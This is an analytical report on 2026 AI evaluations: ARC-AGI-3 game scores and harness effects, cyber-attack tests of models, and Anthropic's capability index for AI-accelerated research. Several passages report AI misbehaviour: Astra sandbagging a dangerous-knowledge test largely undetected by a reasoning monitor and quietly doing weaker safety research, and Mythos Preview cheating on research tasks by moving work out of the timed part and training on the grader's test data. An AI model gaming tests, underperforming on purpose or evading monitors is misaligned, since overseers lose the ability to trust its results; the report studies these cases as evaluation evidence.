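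According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. In ls20, the player explores by pressing keys to see what happens, and models the game by turning the results into rules that predict the next screen. The player sets a goal by working out that the aim is to deliver the symbol, then plans a route and corrects it when something unexpected happens. The earlier benchmarks mostly tested modelling.

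In its analysis of the spring models, ARC Prize says the games measure "agent autonomy" because agents used for work also meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools and problems that nobody described in advance. A model that had copied itself to an unfamiliar server would have to explore it much as it would a new game. But every game can be won, follows fixed rules and has a definite end, and a person can usually finish one in under 20 minutes.

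The designers learned from the preview that some games could be beaten by blind search. The best entry in the preview competition scored 12.58%, using about 256,000 actions and a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. For the full version, the designers required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in tutorials. They also made the 110 unpublished games harder than the 25 public ones and different in kind, so that practice on the public games would help less.

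### Counting actions

In scoring a model against first-time human players, ARC Prize counts only moves that affect the game, so the model can think for as long as it likes between them. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

(The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115%.)

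At launch, the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the baseline became the median player on each level on 14 April 2026, when the cap also rose from 100% to 115%. The median includes only people who finished the level, and if their number is even, the slower of the middle two sets the baseline.

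ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match a very fast player. And a player who excelled on all but one level could never reach 100%. Together, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

Suppose that five people finish a level in 12, 18, 20, 31 and 60 actions. The baseline is now 20, and at launch it would have been 18:

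| Model's actions | Score now | Score under the launch rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 81% |
| 40 | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | 4% | 3% |

ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the baseline, so a completed level is now worth at least 4%.

Each level is weighted by its number, so the first has a weight of one and the second a weight of two, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, finished only the first of seven levels in a game called ka59, in 37 actions, and scored 2.04% for the game. That implies a human baseline of 28 actions, since (28 ÷ 37)² is 57% and the first level carries 1/28 of the total weight.

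The overall score is the average across all the games. A model that finished only the tutorial level of a six-level game, at human speed, would score 4.8% on that game. An overall score below 1% therefore means the model failed almost every level, usually including the tutorials.

The human score of 100% means that at least two people solved each game, not that the average person scored 100%. On the public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. OpenAI later estimated the average tester's score on these games at 48%. In *momom2's Shortform*, a forum commenter calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. The scoring exaggerated the gap but did not create it, since 48% is still far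 above any spring model's score.

### The scores from March to November

The scores below are for the 55 semi-private games. They come from *ARC-AGI-3* and from ARC Prize's published results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
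| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider adapter | 99.9% |
| September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's main list does not show which harness was used for each score, but Faisal reports that GPT-6.2, like Astra before it, reached 100% with a provider adapter.

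Google and Anthropic both passed 97% within ten weeks of Astra, so the jump was not limited to one company. It is unclear how much of it came from training on generated games that resemble the benchmark's, though the differences between the public and hidden games make close imitations harder to produce.

Nobody could have used the first four rows to predict the jump. When scores are near zero, the difference between two models may come down to a few tutorial levels, and Opus 4.7 scored below its predecessor. Evidence from such a score that AI lacks a capability goes out of date quickly. Someone who took GPT-5.5's 0.43% as a sign that AI could not navigate unfamiliar environments would have been wrong about OpenAI's next model.

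### What the spring models got wrong

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 attempting the public games to find out why the models did so badly. Its staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

The most common failure was identifying what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player must turn and dip a bucket to reproduce a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had found that one key turned the bucket and another released the paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored 0%.

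Models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 took ls20, the game with the symbol, for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. Models likened other games to Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding why. In ka59, Opus 4.7 wrongly believed that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it won anyway. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. It had in effect found a shortcut rule of the kind that Beger and colleagues found in ConceptARC. Its mistake became clear only on the second level, and a puzzle score would have counted the first win in full.

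Opus quickly settled on a theory, often a false one, and acted on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to think of the right idea but less likely to stick to it.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) casts doubt on part of this diagnosis. It explains that the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold about 40 screens at most.

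A model that has to work out the game again at every move will probably keep switching between interpretations of it, so the test may partly explain why GPT-5.5 didn't settle on one. This is less clear for Opus 4.7, because Anthropic's interface may already have had memory features that OpenAI's older one lacked.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old history instead of cutting it off. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products, and neither contains information about the games.

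Chollet accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejected any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided the tester reports them along with the cost.

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The standard harness has the same minimal interface for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both at every level of reasoning effort:

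| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

In the first row, reasoning is switched off, so there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Most of that 61-point difference probably comes from how the harnesses handle the game's history. Oddly, Astra did worse in the standard harness with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

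Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, objected to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the first score used the adapter and the second used the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the two scores side by side and mentions Astra's different harness only in a footnote. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes an OpenAI estimate that Sol would have scored about 30% with the newer harness.

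Constantin is right about the comparison, but the headline is overstated. If Sol scores about 30% and Astra 99.9% in the same harness, the 70-point difference comes from the model. Astra also scored 55 points higher than Sol in the standard harness.

### Which score suits a claim about danger

The standard harness is useful for comparing companies because it treats all models alike. It also measures how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

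A claim about dangerous capability concerns what a model could do in real use, or for someone who badly wants it to succeed. Neither a customer nor an attacker would delete the model's reasoning after every step, so 99.9% is the better figure for this purpose. The choice of score can also change a decision. If a company ran dangerous-capability tests only on models that scored above 20%, it would have tested GPT-5.6 Sol at 30% but not at 7.8%.

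Testers who want to know the upper limit should also try harnesses stronger than the adapter. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 98.98% for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in July, weeks before Astra. The paper's harness, Schema, has the model write the rules of the game as a computer program. The model checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, then plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game.

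*Schema* (2026) reports these results for all 25 public games and their 183 levels. The public games are easier than the hidden ones, and the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a stronger setting and kept the better result. Still, Sol's official score on the same games was 13.3%. At least on the public games, people prepared to build the right software could already get most of the ability in July that Astra showed in September.

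A high score with a custom harness is weak rule-in evidence for autonomy, because the people who built the harness may have supplied the crucial ideas. ARC Prize hired researchers to develop harnesses on three public games and then tried these on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The objection to custom harnesses is weaker when the aim is to rule out misuse, since an attacker can supply ideas too.

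### Symbolic notes and fewer moves

Astra's notes were unusually precise. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for recording where objects were in the games, what each control did and what to do next. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, which it identified by their colour numbers. Other notes listed the coordinates of the controls, or the turn number and the player's position.

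When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with the screen. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of the isolated environment where it ran the code.

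Astra's notes are somewhat better evidence of how it played than the rules that models stated in the ConceptARC study are of how those models solved their tasks. This is because Astra had to rely on its notes for later moves in the standard harness, so a wrong note would soon have hurt its play. But the notes are not a full record of its reasoning.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it generally needed about as many actions as people did. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, even on games that AI could finish.

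The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because the score counts actions but not thinking. People had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and no notepad. Astra could reason at length before each move, at a cost of about $315 per game, compared with about $13 plus a small bonus for a person. But the number of actions matters for some dangers. For example, an intruder that needs only a few trial moves to understand an unfamiliar computer system gives defenders less to notice.

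### Reactions to Astra's result

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" at a press briefing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted a few days later that AGI had arrived.

ARC Prize did not agree, although it called Astra a "step-function change" and a major milestone. It had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, which even a perfect score on 55 games can't establish. Astra also missed more than a third of the available score in the standard harness, which ARC Prize expects a future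 AGI to handle.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist known for criticising AI hype, objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus's first reaction to the model itself, quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was more favourable. He noted multiple reports of "a genuine advance" and felt vindicated by Astra's use of symbolic models of the world, which he had advocated for nearly a decade, but he wanted to see more.

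The main doubt is how well such models would hold up outside the games. A short list of rules can describe a small world completely if the rules never change. But in a company's computer network, other people are active, software changes without notice, and some effects of an action never appear on the screen. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is not evidence that it can cope with these conditions, though it may well be able to.

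The argument over the word "AGI" matters little for judging danger, because a model doesn't need to be able to learn every human skill to break into computers or speed up AI research.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI treats it as High in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement.

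These ratings rely on direct evidence, and the card does not list ARC-AGI-3 among the tests for them. In one cybersecurity test, Astra had to attack a widely used browser without expert guidance. Within 29 hours it had found previously unknown flaws and built an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. One of the five self-improvement tests used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High.

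OpenAI was right to rely on these tests. It could not have inferred from Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score that the model was Critical in one area and below High in another. A low score would have been no better a guide, since models that scored near zero in the spring were already skilled at cyber-attacks. The score also has no obvious place in OpenAI's framework, because autonomy itself is not one of the three rated categories.

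A high general score may still help evaluators interpret weak results elsewhere. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also found that it probably could not reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this secretly on a test of dangerous knowledge, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI later reported that Astra had done weaker work on some safety research without saying so. If a model that masters unfamiliar games does badly on a research task, evaluators have more reason to check whether it was trying.

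### Low scores among open-weight models

Several models that anyone can download stayed below 10% on ARC-AGI-3 in the autumn, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Some commercial models did no better. ARC Prize's results make it possible to compare their scores on the games and the grid puzzles:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
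| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the start-up Thinking Machines, are two points apart on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3's games. So ARC-AGI-3 still separates models below the frontier, and it measures something that ARC-AGI-2 does not. Part of the difference may be that developers had more time and material to train for grid puzzles. The low scores are not a good measure of how far behind open-weight models in general are, because several of the low scorers are small, cheap versions of larger models and the list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Kimi K3, a much stronger open-weight model.

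The harness may matter as much here as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline. According to ARC Prize, the group's earlier entry, which won a prize halfway through the competition, was a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python code.

Tufa Labs built its software for these games, and it might be useless for anything else. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can build similar software for their own task or train the model further, and the developer can't take the model back. A score below 10% in someone else's harness is therefore very weak evidence of what users will be able to make such a model do.

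## Cyber-attack skill in models that scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3

The leading models of spring 2026 can be used to test whether a low score on a generalisation benchmark can rule out a dangerous capability. All those that ARC Prize had tested on ARC-AGI-3 scored below 1%, and in the same months AISI and the developers tested several of them on cyber-attacks. If breaking into computers required the ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, these models should have been poor attackers.

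### Claude Mythos Preview

The model best known for cyber-attack skill that spring was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April. Anthropic's equipment could run 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public set drawn from four competitions, and the model solved each of the 35 in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a rough description, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help, and often turned them into working attacks.

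Outside testers gave Mythos Preview a simulated attack on a company network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours, and it was the first model to complete it. It failed a second simulation, of a network that controls industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, fully updated sandbox (an isolated environment for running code).

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only defensive security work. Its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require these restrictions. Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do what an attacker would do. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes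 it as the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with guardrails added.

Mythos Preview would be the obvious example of a dangerous model with a low general score, but it seems to have no public ARC-AGI-3 score, so the argument has to rest on models with known scores. The capabilities chapter of its system card includes no ARC-AGI test. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* announced a record of 1.5% at the start of June, so any score published before then must have been lower. Mythos Preview would not necessarily have scored near zero, though, because it is a close relative of Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, which ARC Prize put at around 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

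### GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI gave AISI early access to it, including a version that refused fewer cyber requests. AISI's main exercise is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

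OpenAI's system card reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published later, gives three in ten. There seems to be no public explanation of the difference, but even the lower figure is a complete takeover by a model that could hardly finish a tutorial level of an unfamiliar game. The two tests differed in many ways:

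| | ARC-AGI-3 | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's result | 0.43% | Complete takeover in 1 or 3 of 10 attempts |
| At the start | The model knows its possible actions but not the aim | The model has an objective and access to the network |
| Content | 55 unpublished games with invented rules | Weaknesses common in real networks, such as outdated software and reused passwords |
| Limit | Five times the human number of actions per level | 100 million tokens per attempt |
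| Cost of clumsy moves | Extra actions lower the score steeply | No penalty for setting off alarms |

AISI also has a set of shorter, self-contained hacking tasks, six of which would take an expert more than eight hours each. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit. Longer tasks are not necessarily harder, though, and GPT-5.5 still failed a third of its attempts at the tasks AISI classes as expert-level, even with 20 times as many tokens.

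The evidence on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, is more mixed. Anthropic's system card for the next model, Opus 4.8, compares both with Mythos Preview, with safeguards switched off:

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.18% | 1.5% | No public score |
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: steps towards a full attack, out of 16 | 3.66 | 5.45 | 9.90 |
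| Firefox: at least partial control | 35.2% | 68.8% | 86.8% |
| Firefox: complete working attack | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The Firefox test used an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine without some of the usual protections. Opus 4.7 could reproduce most known flaws but rarely turned one into a finished attack. GPT-5.5 is the clearer counterexample, because Opus 4.7 could assist an attacker well but was poor at attacking on its own.

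The two kinds of test also rank models differently. On CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's benchmark of long attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 26% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 9%. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Opus 4.8 at 16.6% and Mythos Preview at 29.2%. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that results from different companies are comparable. Opus 4.8 scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.5 on the unfamiliar games but well below it on the attacks.

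### Practised skill

The simplest explanation is that the attacks drew on practised knowledge. Security professionals have written for decades about the kinds of weaknesses in AISI's simulated network. The model had to adapt a little because it had not seen this particular network, but it was combining familiar parts, and an ARC-AGI-3 game has few of those.

GPT-5.5's failures fit this account. In its most open-ended test, OpenAI let the model search for flaws in well-protected real software for days at a time. The model produced credible leads but no complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was judging which leads to pursue in depth and how to turn a crash into control of the program, rather than searching widely enough. On Irregular's short challenges, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 98% of attempts at attacking networks but only 54% of attempts at evading detection.

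Mythos Preview's discovery of unknown flaws may still fit this account. The model could not have memorised flaws that nobody had found, but they may have been of well-known types. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found any entirely new classes of flaw.

Anthropic has offered a different explanation for a later model, Claude Opus 5. It says the model was not specifically trained for cyber tasks and that its skill in them "likely reflects general capability gains". That may well be right, but those gains need not include getting better at learning strange games. A model that gets better at reading code and staying on task for hours will get better at hacking, and practice at ordinary programming develops many of the skills a hacker uses.

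Anthropic's training of Opus 4.7 suggests that cyber-attack skill can be at least partly separated from other skills. Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training while improving its other skills. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but it scored 73% on CyberGym, compared with the revised 74% that Epoch AI uses for Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that the experiment worked, because it comes from one benchmark and CyberGym scores may already have been close to their ceiling.

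### What the ARC-AGI-3 harness may have hidden

GPT-5.5 may have been better at adapting than its score suggested. ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness, which later lowered GPT-6 Astra's score considerably. When ARC Prize tested Opus 4.8, it rewrote the instructions to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because it estimated that doing so would cost about $40,000. The spring scores therefore come from instructions that ARC Prize soon replaced, and part of Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 may come from the new wording.

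It is hard to say how much ability the low scores missed. OpenAI's memory settings roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but tripling GPT-5.5's would still leave it below 2%. A custom harness helped Sol far more, but nobody seems to have published a comparable attempt with GPT-5.5.

AISI, by contrast, gave its models a very large budget and found that they were still improving when they reached the limit. So comparing the games with the attacks partly compares weak elicitation with strong, and it can't prove that hacking is independent of the ability to adapt. Even so, the low score can't be used to rule out the danger, because either hacking doesn't need that ability and the score was irrelevant, or it does and GPT-5.5 must have had more of it than the score showed.

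### How realistic the attacks were

A third possibility is that the cyber tests were too easy, in which case GPT-5.5 was not really dangerous and its low ARC-AGI-3 score was not misleading. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the attacker starts inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. OpenAI reports that AISI made a similar but more cautiously worded judgement about GPT-5.5.

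OpenAI's own simulations include some defences. In one, the attacker has to work out what triggers the network's detection software and avoid it, and too many alarms lock the attacker out for a while. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, including this one, which GPT-5.4 had failed. The pass mark was low, since one success in 16 attempts was enough.

Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated. It built one index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development (turning a known flaw into an attack). On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI attributes this partly to saturated benchmarks and partly to the fact that some comparisons used an early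 version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws is weaker. Among 21 organisations that used it, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools.

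Epoch AI's view that the abilities are not just hype, and that wide access would force companies to fix flaws much faster, seems right. Its index is as artificial as the benchmarks in it, but the new flaws were found in real software. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's public release, which sceptics noted, is weak evidence about its ability, because OpenAI released it with filters and restricted some kinds of security work to approved users. The many small companies with outdated software and nobody watching the network are also real targets.

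### Which attacks need adaptation

Attacking a weakly defended network through known kinds of weakness does not seem to require much ability to handle novelty, and neither does turning a well-described flaw into a working attack, at least when the flaw is of a familiar type. Models can do a good deal of harm this way because they can repeat the same attack against thousands of targets.

Other attacks plausibly do require adapting to unfamiliar situations. A defender who notices an intruder will change passwords, cut connections and lay traps, and the intruder must then respond to conditions that no textbook describes. Hiding for months in a network with undocumented quirks, or inventing a new class of attack, plausibly requires adaptation too. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires new strategies against well-protected targets, and OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 fell short because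 it was weak at finding and exploiting new flaws. GPT-6 Astra, which mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, reached the threshold a few months later. This fits the idea that the most serious attacks require adaptation, but Astra was better than GPT-5.5 at nearly everything, so its skill at the games may be unrelated to its reaching the threshold.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed the industrial simulation because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers along the way. The failure could easily be misread as a sign that industrial equipment was too unfamiliar for the model. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed the simulation in three of ten attempts, so even a failure on a direct test was reassuring for only a few weeks.

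A near-zero ARC-AGI-3 score could not have supported a claim of safety even for attacks that do require adaptation, because in spring 2026 it didn't distinguish between leading models. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones and GPT-5.4 never did, yet their ARC-AGI-3 scores were only about three tutorial levels apart. In the invented group of 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous, any one model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that chance stays the same if all 1,000 score near zero on a test.

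## Anthropic's capability index as a test for AI-driven acceleration

A capability index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single estimate of its general ability. Because it includes both easy and hard tests, it can distinguish between models that all score close to zero on a test like ARC-AGI-3. In April 2026, Anthropic began using such an index to check whether its models had started to speed up the development of their successors.

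### Research tasks that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for automated research. Under the version in force in April, a model could cross it by either substituting for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the second criterion as roughly two years of progress compressed into one. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development.

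Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the threshold. A company that doubles its progress by hiring people or buying chips has not crossed it. A company whose staff write code twice as fast has not crossed it either, because Anthropic expects that doubling progress would take far more than doubling productivity.

For rule-out evidence Anthropic had relied on a set of research tasks, whose thresholds Opus 4.5 had already roughly reached. Each pass mark corresponds to the hours a skilled person would need to reach the same result:

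| Task | Mythos Preview | Highest pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Make a low-level program run faster | 399 times faster | 300 times (40 hours) |
| Forecast a time series (lower is better) | 4.55 | 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speed up the training of a language model | 52 times faster | 4 times (4–8 hours) |
| Train a four-legged robot | 30.9 | 12 (4 hours) |
| Write a compiler | 77% | 90% (40 hours) |

Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks. It cheated in some runs. In the training task it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on them. The model still passed after Anthropic excluded those runs, so the tasks no longer worked as rule-out evidence. Passing them was not good rule-in evidence either, because the tasks were well defined and a computer could check the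 results, unlike much of what researchers do.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not do so this time. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people answer such questions unreliably.

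### One scale for models and benchmarks

Anthropic took its method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Few evaluators publish results question by question, so Ho and colleagues adapt item response theory by treating each whole benchmark as if it were one exam question with a percentage for an answer:

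score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

A computer estimates *C*, *D* and α from the benchmark scores. It starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences between capability and difficulty matter, so the scale has no natural zero. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy language test.

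Their estimates for three familiar models show how this works. Suppose the models take two invented tests with a slope of 4, an easy one with a difficulty of 1.5 and a hard one with a difficulty of 2.6. On the hard test, o3's estimate of 2.51 gives 4 × (2.51 − 2.6) = −0.36, which σ converts to 41%.

| | Capability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 75% | 3% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 98% | 41% |
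| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 99% | 55% |

The easy test hardly separates o3 from GPT-5, and the hard test gives little information about GPT-4o or weaker models, but together they cover the whole range. The formula can also convert a score into a capability. A new model that scores 75% on the hard test has a capability of about 2.87. It can be compared with GPT-4o without taking the easy test, because the scores of other models that took both tests determine the difference in difficulty.

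One number can't describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. But the index predicted METR's time horizons well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithms, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that the index measures something relevant to autonomy, although METR's tasks, like the benchmarks, are well specified and easy to score.

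Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses each model's highest score on each benchmark. Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

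### How the slope ratio works

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plotted the index against time, keeping only models that set a new company record, each at its best setting. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 2 means the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

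The choice of breakpoint matters a great deal. Imagine a company whose index rises steadily from 100 in January 2024 to 128 in January 2026, gaining seven points every six months. In April 2026 it releases a model that scores 138. The table draws each later line straight from the breakpoint to the new model, which is simpler than Anthropic's fit but behaves in the same way:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
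|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 14 | 19.2 | 1.4 |
| July 2025 | 14 | 22.7 | 1.6 |
| January 2026 | 14 | 40 | 2.9 |

All three ratios describe the same models, but an early breakpoint averages the jump with months of ordinary progress, while a late one leaves little besides the jump. The last ratio is also the most sensitive to the new model's score and release date. It would be 2.0 if the model had scored 135, and 1.4 if the company had released it in July instead of April.

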